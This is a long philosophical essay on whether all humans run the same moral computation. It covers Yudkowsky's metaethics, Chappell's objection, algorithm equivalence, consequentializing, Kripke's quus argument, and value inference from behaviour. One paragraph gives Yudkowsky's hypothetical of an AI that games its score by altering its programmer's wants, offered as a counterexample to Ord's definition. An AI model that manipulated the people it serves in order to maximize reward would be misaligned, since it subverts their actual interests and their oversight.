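# When Do Two Agents Run the Same Moral Computation?

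## The claim that all humans share one moral computation

Metaethics is the branch of philosophy that asks what moral words mean and what, if anything, makes a statement such as "lying is wrong" true. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an American writer on artificial intelligence, proposed one answer in a series of blog posts in the summer of 2008. He held that "right" names a computation, so a person who wonders whether an act is right is trying to solve a definite and very complicated problem, much like a person who wonders what 19 times 103 is.

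A *moral computation* is the process that takes a case and returns a moral verdict, described independently of the brain that carries it out. The *unity claim* is that all humans, or nearly all, run the same moral computation. If it is true, two people who disagree about abortion are like two people who get different answers to the same sum, and at least one of them has made a mistake. Otherwise, the two sides in some moral disagreements are not looking for the same answer. Testing the claim requires a *criterion of sameness*, a rule for when two agents count as running the same moral computation. More than one rule is plausible, and they may give different results.

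### Calculators and pebbles

A computation has an input, an output, and a program that determines which output goes with which input. Yudkowsky's usual example is a rectangle of pebbles, 19 along one side and 103 along the other. The input is the pair of numbers, the program is multiplication, and the output is 1957. A calculator can find the answer with transistors, a schoolchild with pencil and paper, and someone else by counting the pebbles. These processes have almost nothing in common physically, but they all carry out the same computation. The concept is useful because it allows predictions. Someone who knows that two calculators have the same circuit diagram can predict, before pressing a key, that both will show the same number for the same input.

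A person can know a program without knowing its outputs. Yudkowsky's *Moral Error and Moral Disagreement* (2008) gives the example of a Turing machine, an idealized computer that reads and writes symbols on a tape. The machine has only six states and two symbols, and a person could describe it aloud in seconds, but before it halts it writes a string of 1s whose length is a number with 1,440 digits. A person might likewise carry a compact moral program without knowing what it returns for a case he has not yet thought through. Yudkowsky imagines someone who watches a man whip a slave and sees nothing wrong, then goes home, imagines himself in the slave's place, and concludes that slavery is wrong. He reaches this conclusion by running the program further, without learning any new fact about the world.

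Calling an output mistaken assumes a position on which computation the device was carrying out. Suppose a cosmic ray hits a transistor and a calculator shows 1959 when the product is 1957. No law of physics was broken, and the reading is an error only relative to multiplication, which the owner took the calculator to be doing. Other calculators can't supply the standard either. If a hundred calculators were each wrong one time in ten, the majority reading would be very good evidence of the product, but it wouldn't be what makes the product 1957. Calling a moral verdict mistaken also assumes a position on which computation was being carried out, and that position is much harder to defend.

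### The question behind "right"

Yudkowsky's *The Meaning of Right* (2008) starts with a toy example of a moral computation, a machine that saves children. The machine searches forward from its available actions and marks every situation it can reach. It also searches backward from situations in which the child lives and marks everything that leads to them. When the two sets of marks meet, the machine has a plan. For this machine, "should" would mean only "leads to the child living".

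A person might press a button because it pulls a string that flips a switch that stops a train that would otherwise hit a child. If asked why the child should live, some people will say the child may grow up to be a scientist. But that purpose needs a reason too, and the chain of reasons eventually reaches a *terminal value*, something valued for itself and not as a means. Humans have many terminal values, so Yudkowsky replaces the human "should" with a long list of questions, such as whether everyone survived, how many people are happy, and whether they control their own lives. He also includes the arguments that would lead a person to revise the list. Nobody can write all of this down, because it is too large and because people can't inspect the workings of their own minds.

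Yudkowsky's *Could Anything Be Right?* (2008) argues that a word can name something its users cannot state. A person totally ignorant of morality, with no starting point, could not tell "I don't know what is right" from "I don't know what is wakalixes", a nonsense word. But a person who can say "I'll know it when I see it" already has something in his head that recognizes what is right, and this determines what he is talking about, even if he has never inspected it.

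Yudkowsky's *Morality as Fixed Computation* (2008) explains what "fixed" means by comparing two calculators. When someone presses 2, plus and 3, the ordinary calculator computes 2 + 3, so the only correct output is 5. The other computes the answer to "What does this calculator output when someone presses 2, plus and 3?", so any output is correct, whether 5, 40 or something else. Yudkowsky thinks people are like the ordinary calculator. Someone who asks what is right is not trying to predict his own decision, and he can decide wrongly.

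This is why Yudkowsky rejected a summary that the philosopher Toby Ord had offered him. Ord proposed that "I should X" means "I would attempt to X were I fully informed", where being fully informed includes knowing the relevant facts and the best philosophical arguments. Yudkowsky objected that, under this definition, changing the speaker's motives would change what is right. He gave the example of an AI instructed to do what its programmer wants. If it scores 20 points for supplying 20 units of something the programmer weakly wants, and 60 points for 30 units of something he strongly wants, it can score highest by altering him to strongly want something easy to supply, such as iron atoms, and then making a great many of them. Everyone in that future would have what they want, but hardly anyone today would call it a good future. Similarly, if a pill made someone want to kill, killing would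 still be wrong.

Ord and Yudkowsky disagree less than this suggests. In the comments, Ord asked what "should" means when used by Mary, who values only her own pleasure but could be persuaded, by certain arguments and no others, to value everyone's. Yudkowsky replied that the meaning includes her responsiveness to those arguments, so it may well be "What maximizes the sum of pleasure?" Ord's formula gives the same result. The remaining dispute is over which changes of mind count. Both would presumably count changes caused by new facts and exclude those caused by drugs. But Ord meant "fully informed" as a description free of moral judgment, while Yudkowsky held that sorting good changes from bad ones is already a moral judgment, made from the person's own starting point.

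If, as that reply holds, a moral computation includes the rules for its own revision, then people's present opinions are a poor guide to whether they run the same one. Two people with identical values today could run different computations, because an argument that would persuade one would not persuade the other. People can also run the same computation while holding very different values today. Yudkowsky gives the example of the ancient Greeks, who he thinks might be horrified at parts of modern civilization but still share a frame of moral reference with people now.

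None of this establishes that the frame is shared. Ord writes Q_P for the question that fixes "should" for a person P, and nothing in that definition guarantees that Bob's question is the same as Sally's. Arbital's *Extrapolated volition (normative moral theory)*, a later encyclopedia-style statement of the view, explicitly states that "right" picks out something fixed for each person at a single moment. A commenter on *Morality as Fixed Computation* remarked that such a position is usually called moral relativism. Whether it behaves like relativism among humans depends on the unity claim. If Q_Bob and Q_Sally are the same question, Bob can be wrong by the standard Sally is using, but if they are different questions, each person may be answering their own correctly.

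### Bob and Sally

The philosopher Richard Chappell used the example of Bob and Sally against Yudkowsky. Bob says that abortion is wrong and Sally says that it isn't, so surely they disagree. But if Bob's "wrong" means "prohibited by Bob's morality", and his morality does prohibit abortion, then what he says is true, and Sally doesn't contradict him because she is talking about her own morality.

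In *Moral Error and Moral Disagreement*, Yudkowsky questions the step that looks safest, that Bob's morality prohibits abortion. Bob may think so and be mistaken, because what he says can differ from what his own computation would return. He may wrongly believe that fetuses are aware of the outside world. He may have settled on a definition of personhood while confused about consciousness, and would drop it if he understood consciousness better. His Christian upbringing may still influence his judgment, even though he no longer regards it as a reason for anything. Or he may believe that God's word determines what is right, which Yudkowsky counts as a mistake about metaethics that then corrupts many other verdicts.

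People can reach different verdicts for different reasons, as an arithmetic example shows. Suppose three people are told to "combine" 19 and 103, and everyone else takes "combine" to mean "multiply". The first answers 1937 because he multiplied but forgot a carry. The second answers 1854 because he misread 19 as 18, though he multiplied correctly. The third answers 122 because he took "combine" to mean "add". The first should correct his answer to 1957 if he is shown his working, and the second should do the same if he is shown the original numbers. The third added correctly, and he will agree that 122 is not the product, since he never claimed it was.

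Bob's leftover upbringing is like the forgotten carry, because it makes him misapply a standard he accepts. His false belief about fetuses is like the misread 19. In either case, if Sally runs the same computation, she can correctly tell him that he is wrong about the question they were both discussing, though she might be the one in error. But if Bob and Sally use "wrong" to refer to different computations, neither has to be mistaken about abortion. Their mistake is thinking that they were discussing the same question. Yudkowsky has Bob concede that they would then agree that they disagree, and both be wrong about that.

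Yudkowsky drew the same distinction four years later in *By Which It May Be Judged* (2012), where three people find a pie and argue over fair shares. One of them might divide by three incorrectly, think there are two pies, or use the word "fair" for a different function. He counts the first two cases as real disagreements, but not the third.

Chappell objected that Bob and Sally could disagree even if one of them were impervious to rational argument, and he found it very counterintuitive to deny this. He also doubted that the physical facts about a brain settle which computation it is running. The second doubt is a bigger problem for testing the unity claim. The arithmetic example stipulated the three sources of difference, but in real life they all sound alike. If Bob says "wrong" and Sally says "not wrong", a listener can't tell from their words whether the difference comes from an error,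 like a forgotten carry, or from a different computation, like addition.

### Paperclips and the sixth decimal place

Yudkowsky does conclude that some agents have no question in common. His example is a paperclip maximizer, a hypothetical agent whose only goal is that there be as many paperclips as possible. It would act at cross purposes with a pencil maximizer, but in his view the two wouldn't disagree about anything. They are "just different optimization processes", systems that steer the world toward different outcomes. A human who argues with the paperclip maximizer about justice won't persuade it, even if it knows everything the human knows, because it isn't computing rightness at all.

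Yudkowsky strongly advises against saying that another human runs a different moral computation. That claim concerns everything the other person could ever come to accept, and a heated argument reveals very little about that. He also expects humans to share a moral computation because of an evolutionary argument for the psychological unity of the species. He extends this presumption even to psychopaths. In his view, a psychopath who, fully informed, would choose to take a pill that gave him ordinary concern for others still shares a moral frame with the rest of humanity. Yudkowsky grants that some psychopaths might refuse the pill.

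At the time, one reader suspected that many ordinary people would take a pill in the other direction if the social penalty were low. Another asked what data had persuaded Yudkowsky of unity, and why he set aside the visible variation among people. These objections are fair. The argument in the 2008 posts supports placing the burden of proof on anyone who says "we have nothing to argue about," but it does not show how often someone could meet that burden. Yudkowsky's own wording is milder than the full unity claim. He wrote of "much cause to hope for overlap and coherence" among neurologically intact humans.

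He also doesn't require the two computations to be identical. He has Bob and Sally consult a procedure about which wire to cut on a bomb, and lets their versions of it differ "in the sixth decimal place" so long as both pick the same wire. In the abortion dialogue, Bob is content with a match to the third decimal place. Some tolerance is surely needed, or no two people would ever share a morality. But whether a difference is small enough to ignore depends on the case. Two judges might add up the reasons for and against an act and permit it when the total is above zero. If one gets 0.000001 and the other gets −0.000001, their totals differ only in the sixth decimal place, but the first judge permits the act and the second forbids it. People also tend to argue about closely balanced cases like this, so saying that two computations are nearly the same settles little until someone specifies which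 differences matter.

Two calculators could be compared by their circuits, but nobody has a circuit diagram for Bob or Sally, so a criterion of sameness has to use something else. One candidate is agreement after *idealization*, where two agents run the same moral computation if their verdicts would match after each was improved in some specified way, such as by gaining full information or having known errors removed. Another is shared structure, where two agents run the same computation if they follow the same procedure, even if they weight its inputs differently. A third is response to reasons, where two agents run the same computation if each would accept the other's reasons for or against an act as reasons, once they understood them.

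## Same verdicts and same procedure

We can compare two agents by whether their conclusions agree after idealization or by whether the reasoning behind those conclusions has the same structure. Computer scientists face a similar choice when they ask whether two programs are the same, and programs are easier to inspect than people.

Two computations f and g are *extensionally the same* over a stated set of inputs, the domain D, if f(x) = g(x) for every x in D, regardless of how each reaches its output. They are *intensionally the same* if they follow the same procedure at a stated level of detail. Someone has to choose the domain and the level of detail, and much of the difficulty in deciding whether two computations are the same comes from those choices.

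### Putting exam papers in order

A teacher wants a stack of exam papers in alphabetical order. With *insertion sort*, she takes the papers one at a time and slides each into its place among those she has already sorted. With *mergesort*, she splits the stack in half and keeps splitting until every pile holds one paper. Then she merges the piles in pairs, each time taking whichever top paper comes earlier in the alphabet. If no two students share a name, both methods produce the same order, so over such stacks they are extensionally the same but intensionally different. For 1,000 papers in random order, insertion sort takes about 250,000 comparisons between names, and mergesort takes fewer than 10,000.

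Whether two methods are extensionally the same depends on the domain. A third method, *quicksort*, picks one paper, divides the rest into those that belong before it and those that belong after, and sorts each pile the same way. Suppose two students share the surname Smith and the teacher looks only at surnames. Mergesort in its usual form keeps the two Smiths in the order she received them, while quicksort may swap them. So mergesort and quicksort are extensionally the same over stacks without repeated surnames, but not over all stacks. Two people might likewise agree on every case about adult humans but disagree about embryos or animals.

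Noson Yanofsky's *Galois Theory of Algorithms* (2010) distinguishes programs, algorithms and functions. Many programs can implement the same algorithm, as when two programmers each write their own version of quicksort. Many algorithms can also compute the same function; quicksort and mergesort, for example, both sort a list.

### From outputs down to hardware

David Marr, a British neuroscientist who studied vision, proposed three levels for describing any system that processes information. The computational level concerns what the system computes and why. The algorithmic level concerns how it represents its inputs and what steps it takes. The implementation level concerns the physical parts that carry out the steps. A shop till, for example, computes sums, because the total shouldn't depend on the order in which the customer puts down the goods. It might add decimal digits from right to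 left and carry, or work in binary, and it might do either with gears or transistors. Varma (2014) points out in *The subjective meaning of cognitive architecture* that several other cognitive scientists proposed similar schemes.

One of them was Zenon Pylyshyn, whose *Computation and cognition* (1980) treats both people and computers as systems governed by rules that act on symbols. In his terms, two systems are *weakly equivalent* if they give the same outputs for the same inputs, and *strongly equivalent* if they also run the same program. Comparing programs requires knowing which operations are basic. *Using Functional Analysis to Explain Cognition*, a chapter of a textbook on cognitive psychology, calls the set of basic operations the system's architecture. For a child who has learned to subtract but not to divide, subtraction might be basic, and division would have to be built from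 it.

This gives four standards of sameness, each usually stricter than the last: the same outputs, the same steps, the same steps built from the same basic operations, and the same physical parts. A moral computation, as defined here, doesn't depend on the brain that carries it out, so the last standard is irrelevant to the unity claim. "The same moral computation" could mean any of the other three.

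We can test for weak equivalence by comparing verdicts, but strong equivalence needs other evidence, such as how long people take or how they describe their thinking. *Confirmation and the Computational Paradigm* argues that no such evidence can decide between rival models of a person's procedure unless the states in the models correspond to types of brain state. That may be too strong. If a clerk's sorting time quadruples whenever the stack doubles, insertion sort is a much better guess than mergesort. But that guess depends on assuming that each comparison takes about the same time, which is already an assumption about the clerk's brain.

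### When two algorithms are the same

The logician Richard Shore once asked for a precise definition of when two programs, perhaps in different languages, express the same algorithm. Computing the same function was not to be enough. Blass, Dershowitz and Gurevich (2008) argue in *When are two algorithms the same?* that no such definition exists. Shore wanted an *equivalence relation*, which sorts things into groups that don't overlap. This requires that everything is the same as itself, that if A is the same as B then B is the same as A, and that if A is the same as B and B is the same as C then A is the same as C.

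One example from Blass and colleagues is Euclid's method for finding the largest number that divides two others. In the usual textbook version, one divides the larger number by the smaller, then the smaller by the remainder, and so on until there is no remainder. For 100 and 8, this takes two divisions. Dividing 100 by 8 leaves a remainder of 4, and dividing 8 by 4 leaves none, so the answer is 4. Euclid himself repeatedly subtracted the smaller number from the larger, which takes 13 subtractions here. Most mathematicians call both versions the Euclidean algorithm. Someone choosing a method for a child who can't divide would have to treat them as different, but someone extending the idea to polynomials might not care. Blass and colleagues conclude that different purposes lead to different notions of sameness.

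A finer description doesn't settle the matter either, because a difference that is visible at a higher level can disappear at a lower one. On a very simple computer that writes the number 5 as five strokes, the natural way to divide is to subtract repeatedly, so the two versions become the same program.

Even when we fix one person and one purpose, each algorithm in a series can be the same as the next while the first and last are different. Blass sorts his own exam papers by dividing them into small stacks, sorting each stack by insertion, and merging the sorted stacks in pairs. Let s be the smallest stack size he allows, and suppose he halves the pile until each stack holds at least s papers but fewer than 2s. With 64 papers and s = 1, he gets 64 stacks of one paper each, and the method is pure mergesort. With s = 33, he never divides the pile, and the method is pure insertion sort. Raising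 s by one at a time leads from mergesort to insertion sort, but no single increase looks like a change of algorithm.

People could form a chain like this too. Each person's moral procedure might differ from her neighbour's only by an adjustment that nobody would call a change of procedure. The unity claim would then hold for every pair of neighbours but could still fail for the two people at the ends.

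This argument uses examples to make a point about an intuitive notion, so it doesn't rule out precise definitions. For instance, one can require two programs to pass through exactly the same states in the same order, though Blass and colleagues find this too strict to match what people mean by "the same algorithm". Yanofsky had defined his own relation in *Towards a Definition of an Algorithm*, while granting that whether two programs are essentially the same is "really a subjective decision". Someone who says that all humans follow one moral procedure can therefore mean something definite, but only after choosing a level of detail, and they need a reason for that choice.

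### Checking every case

Extensional sameness has a precise definition once the domain is fixed, but no general method can test programs for it. If there were such a method, we could use it to determine whether any program P eventually finishes on any input x. We would write a program Q that ignores its own input, runs P on x, and then outputs 0, and a program R that outputs 0 immediately. Q and R compute the same function exactly when P finishes on x, so testing them for sameness would solve the *halting problem*. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no program can do this. Equivalence of programs is therefore *undecidable* in general, though people can still prove it for particular pairs, such as insertion sort and mergesort.

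Human judges don't face this obstacle if the domain is a finite list of cases and each judge always reaches a verdict. An observer could compare two judges' verdicts on every case, if we set aside for now which function a judge computes when he sometimes makes mistakes. In practice, though, the list is too long to go through.

Suppose cases differ in only five yes/no features: whether the act kills someone, whether the harm is intended, whether the victim consented, whether the act breaks a promise, and whether it benefits more people than it harms. There are 2⁵ = 32 possible cases. If a judge can call each one permitted or forbidden, there are 2³² = 4,294,967,296 possible verdict functions. Suppose two judges are compared on 20 of the cases and agree on all of them. There are 2¹² = 4,096 possible sets of verdicts the second judge could give on the remaining 12, and only one matches the first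 judge's. If all 4,096 were equally likely, the chance that the judges agree on all 32 cases would be about 0.02%.

Real cases have many more features. Twenty yes-or-no features give 1,048,576 possible cases, and a judge who delivered one verdict a minute for eight hours every day would need about six years to decide them all.

In practice, if two people agree about 20 varied cases, most observers would expect them to agree about the next one, and the observers would probably be right. But this expectation depends on an assumption about procedure. Suppose the observer knows that both people give each feature a fixed weight, add up the weights, and forbid an act when the total passes a threshold. Only 94,572 of the 4.3 billion functions on five features fit that description, and well-chosen cases would narrow them down quickly. So a claim that two people would agree on new cases usually rests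 on a guess about how they think, even when the criterion of sameness covers only verdicts.

### Clara and David

Suppose two judges, David and Clara, agree on every case. David applies duties, including a duty to keep one's promises even if breaking one would prevent others from breaking theirs. Clara is an *act-consequentialist*, which means she ranks outcomes and permits an act only if no alternative has a better outcome.

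Abe can prevent Bert and Carl from each breaking a promise by breaking one of his own. David forbids this. If Clara scored every broken promise at −1, she would tell Abe to break his, because one breach is better than two. To match David, she has to count broken promises as part of the outcome and also treat Abe's own promise differently. She could score Abe's promise at −3 for everyone, but then Bert would have to break his promise whenever this would stop Abe from breaking his, and David forbids that too. So she scores the agent's own breach at −3 and anyone else's at −1, whoever the agent is. Abe then gets −3 if he breaks his promise and −2 if he keeps it, so he should keep it.

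This still fails if Abe could prevent four breaches, since −3 is better than −4. David's rule has no exceptions, so Clara has to rank every outcome in which the agent breaks a promise below every outcome in which he doesn't.

*Consequentializing* means building a rival theory's verdicts into a ranking of outcomes. Clara's two adjustments are the main steps of this method, which Marius Baumann's *Going Algorithmic* traces to a 1993 article by the philosopher James Dreier. The philosopher Douglas Portmore turned it into the general thesis that for any remotely plausible non-consequentialist theory, some consequentialist theory gives the same verdicts.

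Benjamin Sachs proposed the reverse trick, copying a consequentialist theory with a list of commands, one for each verdict, such as "don't kill Jones". In the example with five features, a judge could memorize a table of 32 entries and agree with Clara every time, but it's hard to believe that this would make him share her morality.

Portmore's thesis has exceptions if the ranking must meet certain conditions. In *Consequentialize This*, Brown (2011) counts a theory as consequentialist only if, in every choice, the right acts are exactly those at the top of one complete ranking of possible worlds. If x is right and y is wrong in some choice, the ranking puts x above y, so y can never be right when x is available.

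Brown gives the example of a theory that permits any act whose total well-being is at least 80% of the best available. If the options have totals of 120, 100 and 80, the cutoff is 96, so 100 is right and 80 is wrong. If the 120 is replaced with 60, the cutoff falls to 80, so 100 and 80 are both right. No single ranking can put 100 above 80 in one choice and level with it in the other. Brown also excludes theories that sometimes make every available act wrong, since a complete ranking of finitely many options always has at least one option at the top. Hurley's *The Consequentializing Argument Against...Consequentializing?* (2022) argues that Kantian and Aristotelian ethics can't be consequentialized either.

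Clara fails Brown's test because she ranks the same two worlds one way for Abe and another way for Bert. Brown would deny that there is a single "good" that she wants everyone to maximize. This bears on whether she counts as a consequentialist, but she and David still reach the same verdicts. The limits show that for some judges who apply duties, no judge like Clara reaches the same verdicts. They don't settle whether she and David share a morality.

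### Whether they share a morality

Dreier thinks they do. In his view, a theory and its consequentialized counterpart differ only in notation, like 100 degrees Celsius and 212 degrees Fahrenheit. Clara and David will never give Abe, or anyone else, conflicting advice. If they seem to disagree about whether a broken promise makes an outcome *bad*, Dreier would ask what further difference this makes.

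Dreier uses the example of John Rawls, who held that equality helps to make an act right without making its outcome good. Someone else might say that equality makes the outcome good and therefore helps to make the act right. Dreier expects the two to realize quickly that they have "only a notational difference" (quoted by S. Andrew Schroeder in *Consequentializing and Its Consequences*, 2017). He bases this on Philippa Foot's claim that people have no firm idea of a good outcome apart from their idea of what to choose. If so, "Abe ought to prefer the world where he keeps his promise" adds nothing to "Abe ought to keep his promise".

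The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Consequentializing* uses a case from Frank Jackson to question that last step. Wonderful things will happen if a man raises both arms, dreadful things if he raises only his left, and tolerable things otherwise. He could raise both, but he knows that if he raises his left arm he won't raise his right. Some philosophers say he ought not to raise his left arm, since the result would be dreadful. Others say he ought to, because raising it is part of the best thing he could do. Both groups rank the outcomes identically but disagree about what he ought to do, so a ranking of outcomes doesn't by itself determine the verdicts.

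The main reason to think that Clara and David have different moralities is that a moral theory also explains its verdicts. Portmore himself makes this point, and Schroeder uses it against Dreier. Clara thinks breaking the promise is wrong because of how the outcomes rank, whereas David thinks the outcome is worse, if it is, because breaking a promise is wrong. In Brown's analogy, making a blue copy of a red house doesn't change the color of the red house. Making a consequentialist copy of David's theory might likewise leave his theory unchanged. Baumann treats theories with the same verdicts as rival explanations of the same data. On that view, two people's verdicts alone could not show that they share a morality, however many were compared.

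But it can be hard to say where the explanations differ. Suppose the mafia will kill five strangers unless someone kills a sixth. David says that killing the sixth would treat that person as a mere means. Christopher Howard objects that Clara can't say this and must appeal to the agent's preference for keeping his own hands clean. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy answers that Clara can also start from the victim, by saying that people owe him respect, so they ought to prefer outcomes in which they don't use him as a mere means, and killing him is therefore wrong. She and David would then start from the same fact and reach the same verdict, and differ only in her extra step about preference. Whether they follow two procedures or one depends on how detailed the description is, as it did with Euclid's two versions.

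A more telling difference appears when beliefs change. Two people might both think that acts are right exactly when they maximize pleasure, one because a perfectly good God wills it and the other because those acts have the best outcomes. According to the encyclopedia, if the believer became convinced that God wills torture for fun, he would have to concede that torture is right. The other person's view would stay the same. Franz Dietrich and Christian List's formal account of reasons distinguishes such differences from differences in verdict.

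Dreier could reply that these two people were never extensionally the same, if D includes the judge's beliefs as well as the case. This is a good reply, and it fits the account in the 2008 posts, where a person's moral computation includes how he would respond to arguments. But it makes the verdict criterion much more demanding, because many differences in procedure then become differences in output. If two judges still gave the same verdicts under every change of belief and every argument, Dreier's claim that they differ only in notation would be quite plausible.

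Clara and David probably wouldn't match. Suppose Clara gives the agent's own promises extra weight because she thinks people have a special responsibility for what they do, which is how consequentialists often defend such rankings. David's rule doesn't rest on that idea. If a philosopher persuades them both that people have no such special responsibility, Clara will score every broken promise at −1 and tell Abe to break his, while David will still forbid it.

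## Telling an error from a different standard

Clara and David were easy to compare in one respect, because neither ever made a mistake. Real judges get tired, forget things and play favourites, so their verdicts reflect both their standard and their mistakes in applying it. We have to know which computation a fallible person is running before we can apply any criterion of sameness.

Suppose Bob condemns anyone who lies to a customer. Then his brother lies to a customer about the mileage of a used car, and Bob says this was fine. Affection may have made Bob misapply his standard, or his standard may have an exception for family, in which case he applied it correctly.

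### Chappell's objection

In August 2008, Richard Chappell asked Yudkowsky in the comments on *Moral Error and Moral Disagreement* exactly which empirical facts define Bob's morality. When Yudkowsky's next post still didn't specify them, Chappell asked what would distinguish a world where Bob and Sally mean different things from one where they mean the same thing and one of them miscalculates.

A reader answered that the computation is whatever Bob's brain does when he tries to work out what he should do. Chappell replied that this only raises the question of which computation that is. Describing a brain as running a computation means leaving out most of the physical detail and treating some of what it does as malfunction. Different choices about what to leave out give different computations. Unless some of these choices are correct as a matter of brute fact, the physical facts don't settle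 which computation Bob is running.

Another commenter described a "something maximizer", a machine that receives an object and then makes as many copies of it as possible. Two of these machines with identical hardware will pursue different goals if one gets a paperclip and the other gets a pencil. The commenter suggested that experience might give people their values in the same way. The machines also illustrate Chappell's problem, because their circuits fit two descriptions. We can say that both run the program "copy whatever you were given" on different inputs, or that one runs a paperclip program and the other a pencil program.

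One reader granted that physical facts underdetermine computations but saw nothing special in this, since engineers never have a perfect model of the world either and their bridges still stand. This is a good reply if the problem is missing information, which an engineer can get by measuring the bridge. But Chappell's worry is that two descriptions of Bob could still fit after every measurement was in.

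### Quus and quong

The philosopher Saul Kripke had made a similar argument about addition in a 1982 book on Ludwig Wittgenstein. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Rule-Following and Intentionality* (2022) describes it as follows. A person has never dealt with numbers larger than 57. Asked for 68 + 57, she answers 125. A sceptic tells her that the answer should be 5, because in the past she used "plus" to mean a different function, *quus*:

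x quus y = x + y if x and y are both below 57, and 5 otherwise.

If all her past sums used numbers below 57, they fit quus as well as they fit addition. Kripke calls the sceptic's suggestion wild, but it isn't logically impossible, so some fact about her ought to rule it out. The sceptic allows her a perfect memory and full access to her own mind and behaviour, because he is asking what fact would make it true that she meant addition rather than quus, not how she could discover it.

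If she says that she learned a general rule, such as counting out two heaps and then counting them together, the sceptic can give "count" a deviant meaning too. She might say instead that she was always disposed to answer 125. But some numbers are too large for her to have any disposition to add them, and the sceptic can redefine quus so that it differs from addition only for those numbers. Besides, a disposition concerns what she *would* answer, and the question was what she *should* answer. The encyclopedia article *Rule Following* adds that changing one's dispositions from moment to moment is not intrinsically wrong, whereas applying a word against its meaning is wrong.

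The sceptic's argument has a moral version. Suppose Sally has never thought about an act that affects more than ten billion people. Call an act *quong* if it is wrong and affects at most ten billion people. Sally then reads a story in which someone poisons all twelve billion people on a planet, and she calls this wrong. The sceptic says she has made a mistake, because by "wrong" she always meant quong, and this act affects too many people to be quong. All her earlier verdicts fit his claim. Her principles don't refute it either, because he can read "never poison people" as covering only acts that affect at most ten billion people.

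Nobody will believe this about Sally, but some rival rules are much more credible. Suppose every killing Bob has judged had a victim who was already born. His verdicts fit both the rule that killing any human being is wrong and the rule that killing any human being who has been born is wrong. Unlike quus, both rules have defenders. They diverge when someone asks Bob about abortion, and we can't tell from his past verdicts which one he was following.

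### Competence and performance

Linguists face a milder form of this problem. Following Noam Chomsky, they distinguish a speaker's *competence*, her knowledge of her language, from her *performance*, what she actually says and understands on a given occasion. Performance also depends on memory, attention and luck. Someone who says "the key to the cabinets are on the table" probably knows that "key" takes "is" and said "are" because of the nearby plural "cabinets".

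Performance can also fall short of competence when a speaker makes no slip. "The rat the cat bit died" is an acceptable English sentence. "The rat the cat the dog chased bit died" puts one more clause inside it by the same rule, and most people can't follow it. Many linguists still count it as grammatical and blame the difficulty on limited memory.

In moral judgment, the competence is the moral computation, and a *performance error* is a verdict that departs from the judge's own standard because of slips, fatigue, bias or noise. With this distinction, we could answer Kripke's sceptic that the woman's competence is addition and the limits belong to her memory. But the distinction doesn't determine whether a given limit belongs to competence or performance. Another linguist could write a limit of one inner clause into the grammar and predict the same confusion. The first linguist might reply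 that people can work out the long sentence with pencil and paper. That is good evidence if writing it down relieves their memory without teaching them a new rule.

The same uncertainty arises if we give Bob a quiet week to think about his brother and he changes his mind. The week may have removed a distortion or led him to adopt a different standard.

### Reversed values

*Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) formalizes the problem by dividing an agent into two parts. The *reward function* R represents what the agent values by scoring each action in each situation between −1 and 1. The *planner* p turns a reward function into a *policy* π, which specifies an action for every situation. The planner contains all of the agent's skill, bias and clumsiness. An observer sees only the policy, so any planner and reward function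 with p(R) = π fit the observations.

Every reward function R is compatible with every policy π, because a planner could ignore R and always return π. An observer could therefore say that Bob loves honesty or that he loves deceit, and explain his behavior in either case by choosing a suitable planner.

That planner looks like a cheat, but another construction uses the values. For any planner p, let −p be the planner that treats each reward function as p would treat its negative. Then

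−p(−R) = p(−(−R)) = p(R) = π.

If a rational agent with certain values fits Bob's behaviour, an anti-rational agent with the opposite values fits it too. Suppose Bob keeps a promise. On the first account, keeping it scores 1, breaking it scores −1, and he picks the higher score. On the second, the scores are swapped and he picks the lower. Both accounts still fit if the first allows for mistakes. If Bob breaks promises when drunk, this is a lapse from his values under the first account and a rare case of acting on them under the second.

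More observation won't help, because the theorem already assumes that the observer knows what Bob would do in every situation. Asking Bob what he values won't help either, because the observer would have to use the planner to explain his answer, like any other action.

When several theories fit the data, scientists often prefer the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann measure the complexity of a pair by the length of the shortest computer program that outputs it. Reversing both parts takes only two minus signs, so the reversed pair is about as simple as the original. This assumes a reasonable programming language, since someone could design a language that expresses any chosen pair in one character.

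Simplicity may even favour absurd pairs. One such pair combines a planner that always returns π with a reward function that scores everything at 0. Describing this pair takes little more than describing π, and any pair that fits must contain enough information to produce π. A believable account of a person also has to specify her biases. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. An account of what those people really wanted would have to say how far off each price was. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that this makes the believable pair more complex than the absurd ones, but they don't prove it.

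People routinely guess each other's values, and their guesses often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share *normative assumptions*, beliefs about which values are likely and what counts as roughly rational, which they can't have learned from observation alone. This is some evidence of common ground among humans, but two people could interpret others in the same way and still value different things. The common ground also has limits. In a study the paper cites, Americans and Indians explained the same behaviour in systematically different ways.

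The theorem covers only behaviour. Looking inside the agent could help tell an error from a different standard, but only if we know what its internal states represent. In Armstrong and Mindermann's example, Alice is playing poker against Bob. She has a very strong hand, but Bob is betting as if his were stronger, and she calls his bet. She may want his money and have worked out from the cards that she will probably win. Or she may want to flatter him by letting him win, and have inferred from his confidence that he will. If Alice were a computer program, we could check whether it estimates her chances from a variable called "cards" or from one called "Bob's behaviour". But we would have to be confident that the variables mean what their names suggest, and the states of a human brain have no names.

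### Two calculators

William MacAskill raised the problem of what a device's symbols mean in *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory* (2019). Under functional decision theory, which Yudkowsky helped develop, an agent should choose as though she were setting the output of her algorithm wherever it runs, including in any simulation someone uses to predict her choice. The theory therefore depends on there being a fact about whether two physical processes run the same algorithm.

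MacAskill imagines an ordinary calculator and one from a foreign country. They differ only in that the foreign one shows a minus sign exactly when the ordinary one doesn't. For 2 + 3, the ordinary one shows 5 and the foreign one shows −5. If the minus sign has its usual meaning, the foreign calculator adds the numbers and then reverses the sign of the result. If people in that country use the sign to mark positive numbers, both calculators just add. MacAskill thinks there is no deeper fact about which algorithm the foreign calculator "really" runs. He adds that most theories of physical computation match physical states to computational states, and that because more than one matching is possible, a single process can run many algorithms at once.

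We might work out what a calculator's display means by watching its users. If a foreign shopkeeper hands over five coins when the display reads −5, then −5 means five. The same test works for moral words only if we assume that people usually do what they think is right. Suppose Carol calls every act "forbidden" that Bob calls "permitted", and vice versa. If she happily does what she calls forbidden and punishes people for doing what she calls permitted, most of us would decide that she has swapped the two words. But an anti-rational Carol, who means the same by the words as Bob does but has the opposite values and acts against them, would behave in the same way.

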